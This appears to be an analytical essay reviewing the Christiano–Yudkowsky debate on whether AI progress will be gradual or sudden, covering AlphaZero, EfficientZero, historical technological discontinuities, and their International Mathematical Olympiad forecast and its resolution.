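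Christiano subtracted at least two years for the extra hardware. He also thought that ratings based on self-play exaggerate the gaps between the strongest programs. A difference of 3,200 points implies 100 million wins for every loss, which nobody could observe, so the figure depends on adding up many smaller gaps. These corrections brought his estimate to between seven and nine years. In a later edit he settled on about ten, and agreed that this was "just a lot bigger than 5".

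Yudkowsky distrusted the choice of units and asked what the history of chess programs would look like measured in pawn handicaps. He worried that people had searched the past for a metric that made AlphaGo look predictable. He considered going from a good amateur to a top professional in four years an enormous leap. He also doubted that the programs of 2012 had been that good, since they might have earned their ranks under special conditions such as fast games.

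Christiano answered that he was using "stone" only as a name for a fixed number of Elo points, which Yudkowsky accepted. Christiano added that his graph of Go progress dated from 2014, before AlphaGo existed. That is a good answer to the charge of hindsight about the trend line, but it does not cover the corrections he made afterwards. His estimate had doubled in a single morning while he was looking at the same history.

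Christiano's main defense was that Go programs had been neglected. On 14 September he had said that he would measure progress in Go against research spending as well as time, and that the move from a single programmer to a large team at DeepMind should account for much of the jump. Yudkowsky expected that if the curve turned out to be smooth once spending was included, Christiano would say that no such jump could happen with AGI, because by then everyone would already be spending as much as they could.

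Christiano agreed that he was making two separate predictions: that neglected technologies are easier to improve, and that nobody would neglect the technologies that lead to powerful AI. AlphaZero fits the first prediction well but is not evidence for or against the second, which is the one Yudkowsky disputed.

### EfficientZero

The exchange between Christiano and Yudkowsky on 3 and 4 November 2021 began with EfficientZero, a program that learned to play Atari video games from very little experience. Yudkowsky wrote that the result, then only a few days old, was "straight-up falsifying Paul's view" of AI at the frontier if the reports were true. He considered it especially important because DeepMind had worked hard on the program's predecessor, MuZero, and because he saw this line of research as close to AGI.

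EfficientZero learned each game from 100,000 frames, or about two hours of play. MuZero had needed 20 billion frames, or 200 million in a version that replayed past frames, but the numbers are not directly comparable because MuZero also seemed to reach a higher level. EfficientZero's average score was 2.7 times the previous record for the same amount of play. Yudkowsky thought this ratio meant little too. He wanted to know how many frames the earlier programs would have needed to match EfficientZero's score, and Christiano agreed that this was the natural measure. Gwern estimated that the version of MuZero that replayed past frames would have needed about four times as many as EfficientZero.

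Christiano did not find a fourfold gain shocking. He guessed that MuZero had been a twofold improvement on the best program of the year before, which had been a fourfold improvement on its predecessor. On those figures, efficiency had been growing about 2.8-fold a year, so a fourfold gain amounts to 16 months of progress in 12. Even a tenfold gain, the largest that Yudkowsky suggested, would be only a little over two years of progress in one. If Christiano's guesses were right, EfficientZero was a far smaller break than AlphaZero. He suspected that the true gain was more than fourfold, which he said would make it "at least possibly surprising".

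Christiano also thought the record had been easy to beat. It was held by SPR, a program from a smaller academic group. SPR learned to predict in detail what would happen next in a game, while MuZero made cruder predictions but used them to search through possible moves. EfficientZero combined detailed prediction with search, and Christiano thought this combination alone would have beaten the record by a wide margin. Beth Barnes, who later founded METR, found EfficientZero's main addition so obvious that she could not understand why DeepMind had not tried it.

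How much the result surprised Christiano depended on how hard DeepMind had tried before. If it had made a similar effort in 2020 and failed, he would have given a new project of the same size a 10% to 20% chance of big progress. If it had not tried, the result was much less surprising to him.

Yudkowsky replied that the same excuse could be made at the end of the world, because the research that finally produced AGI might also be something that few people had worked on for two years. He asked whether Christiano's view depended on world-changing AI coming from mainstream research. Christiano said that something like this was "definitely a load-bearing assumption". He expected that anything close to transformative AI would have at least a thousand times as much work behind it as learning Atari games from little data. He said he would be truly surprised if the EfficientZero paper proved crucial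 to making robots work.

So far the assumption has held up. The strongest systems of 2026 developed from the language models of 2021, and companies have put most of their money into that line of research. Yudkowsky could still answer that the decisive system has not arrived.

Christiano also objected to how Yudkowsky chose his evidence. A forecaster who gives every jump a 10% chance should expect to see one in every ten cases, so an opponent who cites only the jumps will always seem to be winning. Suppose Christiano gives any benchmark a 15% chance of a jump this year and Yudkowsky gives it 30%. A jump is then one bit of evidence for Yudkowsky's view, while a year without one is only 0.28 bits for Christiano's. Four benchmarks without a jump would therefore outweigh one EfficientZero, but people rarely mention such benchmarks.

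On 19 October, Yudkowsky had shared a graph of benchmark records as a tiny piece of evidence for Christiano's view. He later argued that if EfficientZero should not change anyone's mind, most of that graph should not either, since most of its benchmarks were not highly profitable. Christiano answered that things people work on a lot mostly improve gradually, and that he would rather make predictions. Yudkowsky said he did not know how to find a future event that Christiano would have strong opinions about, because the present always turned out to be too unlike the conditions Christiano had in mind.

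Neither Christiano nor Yudkowsky conceded. They tried machine translation and self-driving cars as topics, and then Yudkowsky suggested arguing more about the past, because it was concrete and they could look up the details. Christiano agreed, and they returned to human evolution.

### Innovations and industries

On 21 September Yudkowsky proposed a description of the disagreement, and Christiano accepted it. Yudkowsky thought of AGI as an innovation, a particular thing that someone builds and that then works. Christiano thought of it as an industry, whose performance is the sum of many people's small improvements.

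In the discussion by Christiano, Ngo and colleagues, which ran from 23 September to 2 October, Christiano gave two reasons for expecting an industry: valuable things usually take a lot of work to make, and the larger the reward, the more people are already looking for it. Yudkowsky agreed that valuable things often take a lot of work, but said that Christiano needed several more premises: that AGI would cost something like $100 billion, that several groups would spend $10 billion first, and that $10 billion would buy a large part of the benefit. In his experience, the core of a research effort often stops gaining from new members at about 50 people.

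**The Wright Flyer.** Yudkowsky pointed out that the Wright brothers built prototypes before their 1903 airplane, but none that flew 80% slower. Christiano replied that the airplane had to become much better before it mattered, which was also why so few people had been working on it. Nate Soares of MIRI used the same example to explain how the two men saw the present. In his account, Christiano thought AI's Wright Flyer was AlexNet, the image-recognition network that started the deep learning boom in 2012, and that the work since then resembled the slow development of commercial aircraft. Yudkowsky thought large insights were still missing, and that the first machine to have them might rapidly become far more capable.

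The later history of flight partly supports both sides. *Discontinuous progress in history* (Grace, 2020) compares airplanes with ocean liners. The Wright Flyer's top speed was about 30 miles an hour, so if it could have crossed the Atlantic in 1903 it would have been only about six years ahead of the trend for ships. But airplanes could not fly that far until 1919, and by then they were about four times as fast as the fastest liner. The record for crossing the Atlantic jumped because airplanes' steady gains in speed could not affect it until their range was long enough. This is the kind of threshold that Yudkowsky expected, although anyone following the speed and range of airplanes could have seen the jump coming.

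**Nuclear weapons.** Christiano regarded the atomic bomb as the most extreme case in the history of technology, but still much less extreme than what Yudkowsky expected from AI. The Manhattan Project took years to build the first bombs and cost about $23 billion in 2018 dollars. Christiano thought it was no coincidence that the United States built them first, since he estimated that it accounted for about 35% of the world's munitions spending. Yudkowsky suspected that someone could make even the bomb look like gradual progress by measuring destruction per dollar across the whole industry.

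Whether nuclear weapons were a discontinuity depends on the measure. Explosives had taken about a thousand years to go from half to twice the power of TNT for the same weight, and the first nuclear weapons reached about 4,500 times. But Grace found no clear improvement in cost. Readers still disagree about which measure is fair. In the comments on *Observed patterns around major technological advancements*, one person stressed the long effort to produce enough uranium and plutonium, and another complained that people pick the metric and the time window to fit a story.

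A commenter on *Conversation on technology forecasting and gradualism*, the published log of the group discussion, suggested that the atomic bomb worked so well at once because its designers had the theory first and could calculate how close they were to the greatest possible yield. By contrast, Thomas Savery built the first commercial steam engine in 1698, 126 years before Sadi Carnot worked out the theory of such engines, and early engines were extremely inefficient. Deep learning has advanced mostly by trial and error, so on this account its early products should resemble early steam engines more than the atomic bomb.

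Yudkowsky cited Bitcoin as evidence against the view that a technology's impact grows in step with the ideas behind it. Earlier proposals such as Hashcash and b-money support him, since they contained several of Bitcoin's ingredients but were never used nearly as widely. But Bitcoin's own growth was gradual. After launching in January 2009, it took about four years to reach a total value of $1 billion and another eight to reach $1 trillion. A sudden invention followed by gradual growth does little to help predict whether the first AGI would be powerful from the start.

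### Counting the jumps

Christiano said on 21 September that the examples of smooth progress were not handpicked, because people had looked at every case they could find. He was probably thinking of work like *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015), which AI Impacts expanded until 2020. It measures a jump by how many years early it came. Suppose a technology stood at 600 units five years ago and had been gaining two units a year, and a new invention brings it to 800. The gain of 200 units would have taken 100 years at the old rate but took five, so the invention came 95 years early. Christiano's calculation for AlphaZero has the same form.

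AI Impacts counted a jump of at least ten years of progress as substantial and one of at least 100 years as large. AlphaZero's jump, at about ten years, is on the boundary of substantial. The researchers examined 38 trends in about 21 areas of technology. Twenty of the trends had at least one substantial jump, and 15 had a large one. In total, they found 88 substantial jumps, caused by 63 events.

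Many of these came from short or irregular records, in which an outlier is not very surprising. The researchers therefore also judged whether each jump was clearly outside any reasonable continuation of the trend, and called it "robust" if it was. Only ten events caused a jump that was both large and robust. Some of them appear below, with what happened next.

| Event | What jumped | Years ahead of trend | Early results |
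|---|---|---|---|
| The steamship Great Eastern, 1850s | Size of ships | About 400 | Lost money for years |
| First transatlantic telegraph, 1858 | Speed of a short message | 2,085 | Failed after about a month |
| Paris Gun, 1918 | Height of a man-made object | 227 | Inaccurate, and of little military use |
| First non-stop Atlantic flight, 1919 | Speed of crossing | 351 | Regular passenger service took 20 more years |
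| Nuclear weapons, 1945 | Power for a given weight | About 7,000 | Destroyed two cities within weeks |
| Intercontinental missile, 1957 | Speed of a weapon crossing the Atlantic | About 500 | Cut the time from Moscow to New York from about 14 hours to 24 minutes |

Large jumps do happen, and Grace found them more common than she had expected. They accounted for about 14% of all progress in the average trend. But most did not change the world when they happened. The first Atlantic telegraph was so slow that a ship would have been faster for messages longer than about 1,400 words. By a rough count, only three of the 21 areas had large effects soon after the technology first worked: nuclear weapons, missiles and the second Atlantic telegraph of 1866. Even nuclear weapons did not give their first owner control of the world, and the Soviet Union had its own within four years.

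Trends in a single feature of a product, such as the size of a ship, had an average of 4.6 substantial jumps each, while all other trends averaged 0.7. This agrees with Christiano's claim that progress is smoother on the things people care about most. Fifteen trends had a sharp change in their rate of progress, and in 14 of them at least one such change coincided with a jump. This pattern favors Yudkowsky, because a jump may be a sign of more fast progress to come.

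The survey cannot show how often technologies jump in general, because AI Impacts looked for cases that seemed likely to contain jumps. It describes its result as a loose upper bound. Four of the ten large and robust events involved crossing the Atlantic, so the list is less varied than it looks. The size of a jump also depends heavily on the curve researchers extend. The Great Eastern was 400 years ahead of the trend if ship size was growing exponentially, but only 11 to 13 years ahead if growth was already accelerating toward a limit, as British navy records suggest. Yudkowsky's worry about metrics chosen with hindsight applies to both sides here.

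The survey includes only two trends in AI, and neither AlexNet nor any chess program between 1984 and 2018 was ten years ahead of the trend. Yudkowsky had guessed, without much confidence, that chess would show a small jump for Deep Blue and another for DeepMind's programs. The chess ratings do not properly test his guess, because they come from a Swedish association that rates programs for ordinary computers and never rated Deep Blue or AlphaZero.

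Grace did not settle whether trends jump less when more people are working to improve them, which was the question that mattered most to Christiano and Yudkowsky. Christiano's explanation of both Go and Atari depends on this being true.

### Whether history applies to AI

Even a perfect count would not have settled the argument, because the participants disagreed about whether it was relevant. Bensinger imagined an alien telling someone in 1800 that new physics would one day allow bombs that destroy cities. He thought that person should estimate how much more such a bomb might destroy by thinking about physics, and almost entirely ignore the history of boats and buildings. He thought AGI was similar, because humans had already shown that general intelligence can take over the world.

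Rohin Shah, a researcher at DeepMind, thought the history still provided a starting point. If about one technology in 20 has a sudden large impact, he would give AI a 5% chance of the same and then adjust for what he knew about it. He saw good reason to raise the figure for a bomb based on entirely new physics, but nothing comparable in AI. He thought the disagreement depended largely on whether general intelligence is different in kind from what neural networks already do.

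A commenter then challenged the 5%, citing a sample of 50 technologies in which 12, or 24%, had a plausible big discontinuity. *A prior for technological discontinuities*, which also describes the sample, estimated that perhaps four of the 50 would meet AI Impacts' stricter standard. Shah found 24% reasonable for a jump at some point in a field's history, but disputed several cases, including the transistor, and thought the right figure for AI was much lower. Another reader pointed out that the 24% covers each technology's entire history, while the argument was about one moment, the arrival of AGI.

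Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of Open Philanthropy, worried about ignoring base rates. If he gave a sudden leap more than a 5% chance because nobody could rule it out on physical grounds, he did not see how to avoid believing countless startups that promised to revolutionize their industries. Ngo thought past cases could help even if intelligence has little in common with steam engines, because they show how rarely people make great leaps of insight and how often people overestimate the difference between an old technology and a new one.

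Yudkowsky complained that gradualists decide too freely which cases count. He argued that someone who expects every successful AI project to have close rivals should also have expected Steve Jobs to find a successor nearly as good as himself at Apple. In Yudkowsky's opinion, Jobs never did. Christiano replied that he expected future technology to resemble past technology, and that this implied nothing about differences between people. Yudkowsky compared the reply to a rule that a coin always lands heads on "Heady" occasions, which are identified partly by checking how the coin landed.

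The comparison is fair as a warning, since Christiano had explained both AlphaZero and EfficientZero by a lack of effort only after seeing the results. But Yudkowsky said that he expected AGI to be unlike earlier technologies and that he did not rely much on base rates. If so, earlier technologies should not count heavily for or against his view, no matter how many developed smoothly or suddenly.

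### Judging events without forecasts

A likelihood ratio requires a probability from each side, and neither man had recorded one for AlphaGo or EfficientZero. Suppose that in 2014 Christiano would have given a ten-year jump in Go a 10% chance and Yudkowsky 20%. AlphaZero would then provide one bit of evidence for Yudkowsky's view. If Christiano would also have said 20%, because so few people were working on Go, it would provide no evidence for either view. Nobody can now find out which number Christiano would have chosen, and he doubted that Yudkowsky would trust his judgments in hindsight.

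One past case, nuclear weapons, is enough to disprove the claim that every important technology arrives gradually. But Christiano described his expectations only as claims about what is "typically true". Testing such claims requires a sample of cases chosen by a fixed rule, and Grace said that a more random sample of trends was still needed.

The arguments about the past produced one forecast. On 28 September, in his reply about Steve Jobs, Christiano said he was glad to be on record expecting progress in machine learning to become less jumpy as the field grew. The early evidence favors him. Claude Mythos Preview, one of the larger surprises of 2026, was about six months further ahead of METR's long-run trend than the model before it, while AlphaZero was ten years ahead of the trend in Go.

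But part of that difference comes from measuring jumps in years of progress. If Go programs had been gaining 400 Elo points a year instead of 200, the same 3,200 points would have been eight years of progress in five, and AlphaZero would have been only three years ahead of the trend. When a field speeds up, a leap of the same size equals fewer years of progress.

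## The International Mathematical Olympiad prediction

In November 2021, Christiano and Yudkowsky recorded probabilities for one event, an AI winning a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO). Contestants must write full proofs for six problems, three in each of two sessions lasting four and a half hours. Each proof earns up to seven points, so a perfect score is 42. Roughly the top 8% of contestants win gold. According to Epoch AI's *What will the IMO tell us about AI math capabilities* (2025), four complete solutions were enough for gold in three of the last ten contests before 2025, and the others required five.

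### From 1% to 8%

The disagreement began with a remark about theorem proving, the use of software to find mathematical proofs. In the comments on the log by Yudkowsky and Christiano, Christiano suggested that theorem proving might be an important early sign of what large models can do, because researchers could test them on it without spending billions on training. Yudkowsky replied that he might be more optimistic about it than Christiano. He expected it to produce amazing demonstrations but not to make money, and he asked Christiano what it would still be unable to do in five years.

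Christiano said he would extrapolate roughly linearly from results like those of GPT-f, OpenAI's 2020 theorem prover. He thought a gold medal was significantly more than five years away. His median guess was that in five years software would solve about 10% of the problems on the olympiad's shortlist, excluding geometry and three-variable inequalities, which are unusually easy to automate.

Yudkowsky thought automated theorem proving had a lot of unused potential. He suspected that it needed a key technique, as Go programs had needed the combination of neural networks with tree search, and that the technique might already be in a paper he had not read. He would not have been at all surprised by dramatic headlines about theorem proving in 2023 and an IMO gold medal in 2024.

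Christiano put the chance of an AI winning a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) in 2024 at about 1%. Another commenter then cited a Metaculus forecast on the IMO Grand Challenge, a public challenge to build an AI that could win gold. The forecasting website gave an 8% chance that an AI would meet the challenge by 2025, with a median date of 2039. Yudkowsky responded by putting his own probability at 16% or more, and later said he had seen the Metaculus figure and doubled it. The challenge also required developers to release the AI as open source before the contest, but Yudkowsky set that condition aside because he wanted to forecast what AI could do, not what companies would publish. Christiano didn't care about the condition either.

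Christiano raised his estimate for 2024 to about 2% and gave less than 4% for the end of 2025. Cotra suggested he specify which medal he meant, and he answered that gold would impress him much more than bronze. He guessed that simple automation without deep learning could already solve 5% to 10% of olympiad problems, and 20% to 40% would not have surprised him if someone made a fairly serious effort. Three solved problems usually earn a bronze medal, so he thought the lower medals were within reach.

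Christiano then looked at the ten contests from 2011 to 2020 and asked what a very impressive theorem prover could have done in each. A gold medal seemed possible in 2011 and 2015, tough but possible in 2012, 2017, 2018 and 2019, and unlikely in the other four years. In four of the six possible years, a contestant could miss two problems and still win gold, so a program could have failed on the problems hardest for machines. Christiano had been relying on his memories of the 2008 olympiad and had underestimated how often four solutions were enough. He doubled his estimate for gold to 8% and kept 4% for the harder achievement of solving the most difficult problem.

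### The terms

Early in 2022, OpenAI announced a theorem prover that had solved many problems from American school contests and two from the IMO. Christiano (2022) marked the occasion in *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer* by setting out both forecasts and offering Yudkowsky a last chance to revise his. They were forecasting whether an AI built before one of the olympiads from 2022 to 2025 would be able to win gold in it under the contest's time limits. Christiano put the probability below 8% and Yudkowsky put it above 16%. After emailing Yudkowsky, Christiano treated Yudkowsky's figure as exactly 16%.

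Christiano's 4% forecast was about the hardest problem, which he chose by a rule set in advance. It was usually problem 6, but it was problem 3 if problem 6 was geometry, or if problem 3 was combinatorics and problem 6 was algebra. Olympiad problems in combinatorics, the study of counting and arranging things, often require an original idea where other problems can be solved with a known method. Christiano expected such problems to be especially hard for machines. Yudkowsky gave no probability for the hardest-problem forecast.

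One reader, who had served on the jury of another elite mathematics contest, thought Christiano had set the two figures too close together. The reader argued that in 2015 a specialized program could have scored 35 points on the five easier problems while being far from able to solve the sixth. Christiano agreed that solving the hardest problem was quite a bit harder than winning a gold medal, but he thought the gap was smaller than the reader believed.

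Neither man staked any money. Christiano instead promised to change his mind in specific ways if an AI won gold:

- **Hard takeoff.** His probability of a very abrupt takeoff would rise from about 30% to 50%, because he would think that its speed depended more on engineering effort and social facts and less on smooth scaling.
- **Transformative AI by 2040.** His probability would rise from about 25% to 40%.

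The first promise, to raise his probability of a hard takeoff from 30% to 50% if an AI won gold, corresponds to a likelihood ratio of 2.3. Combined with his overall 8% probability of a gold medal by 2025, this means he thought gold was about 13% likely if the world was heading for a hard takeoff and 6% likely if not. On the same numbers, a failure to win gold by 2025 should have lowered his probability of a hard takeoff only from 30% to 28%.

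### What the forecast was worth

Christiano gave an AI gold medal a probability of 8%, and Yudkowsky gave it 16%. If an AI won gold, Yudkowsky would gain one bit of credit relative to Christiano, because his probability was twice as high. If none did, Christiano would gain about 0.13 bits, because he gave that outcome 92% and Yudkowsky gave it 84%, a ratio of 1.095. Yudkowsky could gain much more than he could lose because both men thought a gold medal was unlikely.

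Nobody could expect to learn much from such a question. Even if 16% were exactly correct, Yudkowsky's average gain would be 0.16 × 1 − 0.84 × 0.13, or about 0.05 bits. Barnett had suggested finding an event that Yudkowsky thought more likely than not. Yudkowsky answered that it would be very hard to find an event in the next five years to which he gave a 75% chance and Christiano gave 25%.

Christiano first wrote that someone who had trusted the two men equally should trust Yudkowsky twice as much after a gold medal. A reader objected that this was far too strong, since neither had spent much time on the question. Christiano moved the remark to a footnote and agreed that it would be reasonable not to change one's view much. He said the forecast compared a few hours of his thinking with a few hours of Yudkowsky's, while people wanted to know whose model of AI was right.

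Yudkowsky's figure was not especially bold either. Another commenter thought most people working in deep learning would go higher than 16%, and Christiano said he would have preferred Yudkowsky to have the more unusual opinion. One reader forecast 30%, explaining only that the task would be easier than most people thought. That reader scored about 0.9 bits better than Yudkowsky and 1.9 bits better than Christiano.

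### The deadline

The two forecasts referred to slightly different events. Christiano's required an AI built before the contest, while Yudkowsky's concerned whether the technical capability would exist by the end of 2025. Yudkowsky suggested testing this on past problems the AI had not seen in training.

The difference mattered to people trading on *Will an AI get gold on any International Math Olympiad*, a question on the play-money prediction market Manifold. The question would resolve to yes if either man acknowledged success. One trader argued that a gold-level score by OpenAI's o3-mini on the 2024 problems should count if the model had never seen them. Another replied that the model would have to exist before the contest. Christiano said he would judge only by the 2025 olympiad and expected Yudkowsky to agree.

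Before the 2025 contest, he gave detailed conditions in a later comment on *Will an AI get gold on any International Math Olympiad*. The AI had to finish each day's problems within four and a half hours, and only complete solutions would count. It could write ordinary proofs or formal ones that a computer can check. People could translate the problems into a formal language if the translation would not help a human contestant. The company had to choose its system before seeing the problems, and could not make a hundred attempts and report only the one that won.

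Christiano also said he would have raised his forecast to 10% if an AI could attempt the 2025 problems at any time until December, and much higher if it could attempt any past olympiad. How much credit Yudkowsky gets for an AI winning gold therefore depends on which of Christiano's figures an observer uses.

| Christiano's probability | What it referred to | Credit to Yudkowsky |
|---|---|---|
| Under 4% | Gold by the end of 2025, before he studied past contests | More than 2 bits |
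| 8% | Gold by an AI built before the contest | 1 bit |
| 10% | Gold on the 2025 problems by the end of that year | 0.7 bits |

Christiano thought his first estimates were too low because people tend to overestimate the difficulty of tasks in their own field, and because Yudkowsky had picked the topic they disagreed on most. He did not count this as an error about AI, since he had corrected it within a week without seeing any new AI results. But he admitted that the mistake, and a wish to be consistent, had probably kept his final figure too low. He also said that public progress in mathematics since 2021 had been near the 90th percentile of what he expected.

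### The olympiads of 2024, 2025 and 2026

AI systems improved by exactly one problem a year, although the conditions changed.

| Year | Best AI result | Score | Conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | Google DeepMind solved four problems | 28 | Two to three days, with problems translated by people |
| 2025 | OpenAI and Google DeepMind each solved five | 35 | Contest time limits, with problems and proofs in ordinary language |
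| 2026 | Several companies' models solved all six | 42 | Organizers set a time limit for companies that took part officially |

In 2024 DeepMind's AlphaProof solved problems 1, 2 and 6, and a companion program, AlphaGeometry 2, solved the geometry problem. Their combined score was one point short of gold. Christiano had said in advance that a silver medal would not change his views, because he thought the chance of a bronze or silver was perhaps 20%.

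Paul Christiano gave a 4% chance that an AI would solve the hardest problem at the Olympiad. His rule usually treated problem 6 as the hardest, but used problem 3 instead if problem 6 was algebra and problem 3 was combinatorics. This exception applied in the year AlphaProof solved problem 6, which almost no human contestant solved, and AlphaProof failed on problem 3. Even without the exception, AlphaProof had taken far too long for its solution to count. Epoch AI gives some reason to think the exception was sensible. AlphaProof solved problem 6 through a long, tedious analysis of cases that no human would want to read, but made no headway on the two combinatorics problems, which required contestants to understand a deeper structure.

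On 19 July 2025 OpenAI announced that an experimental model had solved the first five problems of that year's olympiad. DeepMind announced the same score two days later. *Google and OpenAI Get 2025 IMO Gold* (2025) collects the statements and the reactions to them. OpenAI said its model worked without tools or internet access, and that three former medalists had graded each proof and agreed on every score. DeepMind gave its model a collection of good solutions to other problems and some general advice on olympiad questions. The IMO's graders marked the DeepMind model's proofs, and the IMO's president confirmed the score, which was exactly the minimum for a gold medal.

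The mathematician Terence Tao warned against comparing such results too simply. A team's score can change greatly if its leader gives it more time, rewrites the questions, submits only the best of several attempts or withdraws quietly after a failure. Tao declined to comment on any result whose method the company had not disclosed beforehand. Christiano's conditions had addressed several of these possibilities, but they also relied partly on the companies' accounts of their own systems.

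The Manifold question resolved to yes on 9 December 2025, and a commenter on *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer* noted that Christiano had confirmed it. Yudkowsky won one bit under the agreed terms.

*Google and OpenAI Get 2025 IMO Gold* described the outcome as less than clear-cut, because Christiano had mainly doubted that an AI could solve the hardest problem, and none did. Problem 6 in 2025 was combinatorics, so it was the hardest under his rule. The event he gave a 4% chance therefore did not happen at any of the four olympiads. This earned him no credit against Yudkowsky, who had given no figure for it. If Yudkowsky had said 8%, Christiano's forecast would have scored only 0.06 bits better.

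The missing solution matters more for another guess Christiano made in November 2021, that an AI that won gold would have only about a 20% chance of solving all six problems. He suspected that Yudkowsky would say at least 50%, since Yudkowsky expected AI to jump past the human level more often. If Yudkowsky had accepted 50%, Christiano would have gained 0.7 bits when the winning models solved only five problems, which is most of what he lost on the medal itself.

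Christiano had also written that a gold medal won without solving the hardest problem would move him in the direction he had promised, but somewhat less. By that rule, his new probability of a hard takeoff should be between 30% and 50%.

AI solved the hardest problem a year later. The 2026 olympiad in Shanghai had 666 contestants from 117 teams, and seven contestants had perfect scores of 42, according to MAA's *Team USA Takes Second Place at 67th IMO* (2026). GMA News' *AI catches up with humans to score 100% at top math contest* reports that two Chinese companies, Huawei and Xiaohongshu, also achieved perfect scores. Companies received the problems after the students had finished, and Xiaohongshu said it allowed no human help and sent its solutions to the organizers for grading. The investor Deedy Das gave the same problems to four other models, from OpenAI, Anthropic, Axiom Math and Moonshot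 AI, and all four scored 42.

### What the gold medal reveals about AI progress

Epoch AI's *We didn't learn much from the IMO* (2025) argues that AI models won their first gold medals mostly through luck with the problems. It uses difficulty ratings by Evan Chen, a coach of the American team, in which higher numbers mean harder problems. The five problems the models solved were rated from 5 to 25, and the sixth was rated 50. Only one other olympiad since 2000 had five problems rated 25 or lower.

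AI systems had already solved harder problems than those five. In 2024, AlphaProof solved that year's problem 6, which was rated 40, and in May 2025 Google reported that its Deep Think model had solved an American olympiad problem rated 30. Gemini 2.5 Pro, which was already on sale, solved the hardest of the five when given four tries. The new models' advance was in reliability, because they could submit only one proof per problem and produced five without a logical gap.

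This argument is persuasive about the months before July 2025, but the forecasts date from 2021. Much of the evidence against Christiano's forecast was available before the contest, when the Manifold market had already reached 45%, more than five times his figure. He had also considered the risk of an easy set of problems, since he knew that an AI would have four chances to get one.

Even people who were following closely were surprised that the winning systems were language models. In Epoch AI's forecast, written shortly before the contest, Greg Burnham gave AlphaProof a 70% chance of gold if Google released its results. He thought the best language model would probably solve about three problems, and gave only a 5% chance that one would solve problem 3 or 6 or show real creativity. Language models then solved problem 3. It was unusually easy for a problem 3, and more than 15% of contestants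 solved it, but Burnham said he had not expected language models to become this good at proofs so soon.

Christiano had expected a different route too. His main worry was that a conventional theorem prover like GPT-f would win gold in a year when four solutions were enough, and something close to that almost happened in 2024. Yudkowsky had expected a win to come from a technique that was still missing. OpenAI said it had developed new methods for tasks whose results are hard to check, and its researcher Noam Brown said the result surprised many people inside the company. That resembles Yudkowsky's account more than Christiano's extrapolation of steady trends, though OpenAI disclosed too little to show whether one new idea produced most of the improvement.

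The result is much weaker evidence about whether progress is continuous, as Christiano had warned in February 2022. There was almost no earlier trend to extrapolate, and so few people had worked on theorem proving that a jump there would not contradict his belief that progress is smooth in crowded fields. He had made similar points about AlphaZero and EfficientZero only after seeing the results, so the explanation deserves more weight this time because he gave it beforehand.

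By 2025 mathematics had become one of the main targets of reasoning models, and the winning systems came out of the largest research effort in AI. If Christiano is right that progress in crowded fields is gradual, the last steps to gold should have been gradual. They mostly were, though they came quickly. OpenAI's Alexander Wei described models succeeding in turn on tests whose problems take top humans about 0.1, 1, 10 and finally 100 minutes. The yearly olympiad scores of 28, 35 and 42 also show no sign of a leap, but a contest with six problems is too coarse to rule one out.

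Gradual progress can still be much faster than people expect. After the market resolved, one reader of *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer* said they had lost track of which models had produced the disagreement, and recalled that people often conflated a slow arrival of AI with a smooth takeoff because Christiano seemed to believe in both. Someone who expected rapid, smooth progress would have given a gold medal a high probability without sharing Yudkowsky's view of takeoff. The result is therefore better evidence that Christiano underestimated the speed of progress in mathematics than that AI progress will be discontinuous.

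Christiano thought that the medal should also count as evidence for Yudkowsky's belief that the future is hard to predict. In the 2021 comments, Yudkowsky had complained that skeptics keep saying an achievement is at least five or ten years away until about two years before it happens. He doubted that anyone could usually rule things out more than two years ahead. Christiano answered that this depends on how long and reliable the forecaster's trend is, and that four years was already a fairly short horizon.

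Forecasters had little warning in this case. In July 2021 their median date for an AI gold medal was 2043. A year later it was 2029, and in July 2023, two years before it happened, the median was still 2028.

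## Why so few bets were agreed

The olympiad forecast was a small result for the effort behind it. On 21 September 2021, Yudkowsky, Christiano and Cotra spent more than an hour looking for something to bet on. Christiano said he had offered ten quantities and would accept any other that Yudkowsky named. Yudkowsky said they should bet on anything narrow enough for his model to count at least vaguely against it. Both men were willing in principle, but the log by Christiano and colleagues ends without a bet.

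### Extending the same trends

Christiano said he would forecast almost everything by extending trends. Yudkowsky answered that any superforecaster could do that, and that he could get the same forecasts by asking one. He would give the same answer as Christiano, for example, on whether computer chips would keep improving at their usual pace for three more years.

Cotra found this hard to accept. Yudkowsky was more confident than Christiano that powerful AI would come soon, so she thought they must disagree about something before 2030. She asked where he would disagree with the superforecasters. He brought up AlphaGo's match against Lee Sedol, one of the events he cited most often against people who extend trends. He recalled that the superforecasters had given AlphaGo a 20% chance of winning, and that he had not disagreed. He grew nervous as the match approached and suggested that a friend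 buy out of a bet on it, but only because he had stopped trusting the superforecasters to know more than he did. He never became confident that AlphaGo would win.

Christiano doubted that their forecasts would match so closely, because he expected to beat superforecasters on most questions about machine learning. He offered to let Yudkowsky use the superforecasters' numbers in bets against him. Yudkowsky did not accept the offer, which would have tested Christiano's forecasting skill more than Yudkowsky's view.

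### Different interests and the cost of expertise

In the comments on his and Christiano's log, Yudkowsky wrote that the two told stories about very different subjects. He cared much less than Christiano about how much money people invested in a company like Intel, and had never really tried to become an expert on it. He had also complained on the first evening that Christiano thought in a different language, and said he was not sure he could translate a phrase like "roughly as fast as the humans" into his own.

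Christiano had already let Yudkowsky choose the subject. He liked to bet on numbers because two people will probably disagree about any given number, but Yudkowsky said, "I don't think I know numbers." Yudkowsky had last suspected he knew an important number when he thought the cryptocurrency Ethereum should be worth significantly more, and he had since become less sure of that.

Learning the numbers needed to bet would have taken time. Christiano listed the kinds of questions he would bet on against superforecasters, including the size of future language models and when robots would manage particular tasks. Yudkowsky said he had decided not to spend energy learning to beat superforecasters in specific fields, even though it might bring him prestige. Christiano thought that was fair, and both were content to compare their intuitions without doing research first.

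Christiano also conceded that bets on numbers might mostly show who knew more facts about an industry and give little evidence about whose way of thinking was better. His failed prediction about Nvidia's markup has this weakness, since someone with either view of takeoff could have made the same mistake.

Yudkowsky suggested in the comments that Christiano could publish his own view of the next five years without an opponent, and get credit if it came true. Christiano asked what anyone would learn if he made 20 forecasts and two of the events happened. If he had given each a 10% chance, he should have expected two to happen, so readers would have some reason to trust his probabilities, but they would not know whether Yudkowsky would have done better.

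### Predictions that pay only at the end

Christiano proposed betting on whether there would be a year of 10% world growth, but he immediately saw a problem: "you don't get to win until doom". He would win as soon as such a year occurred, while Yudkowsky could win only if the world ended without one.

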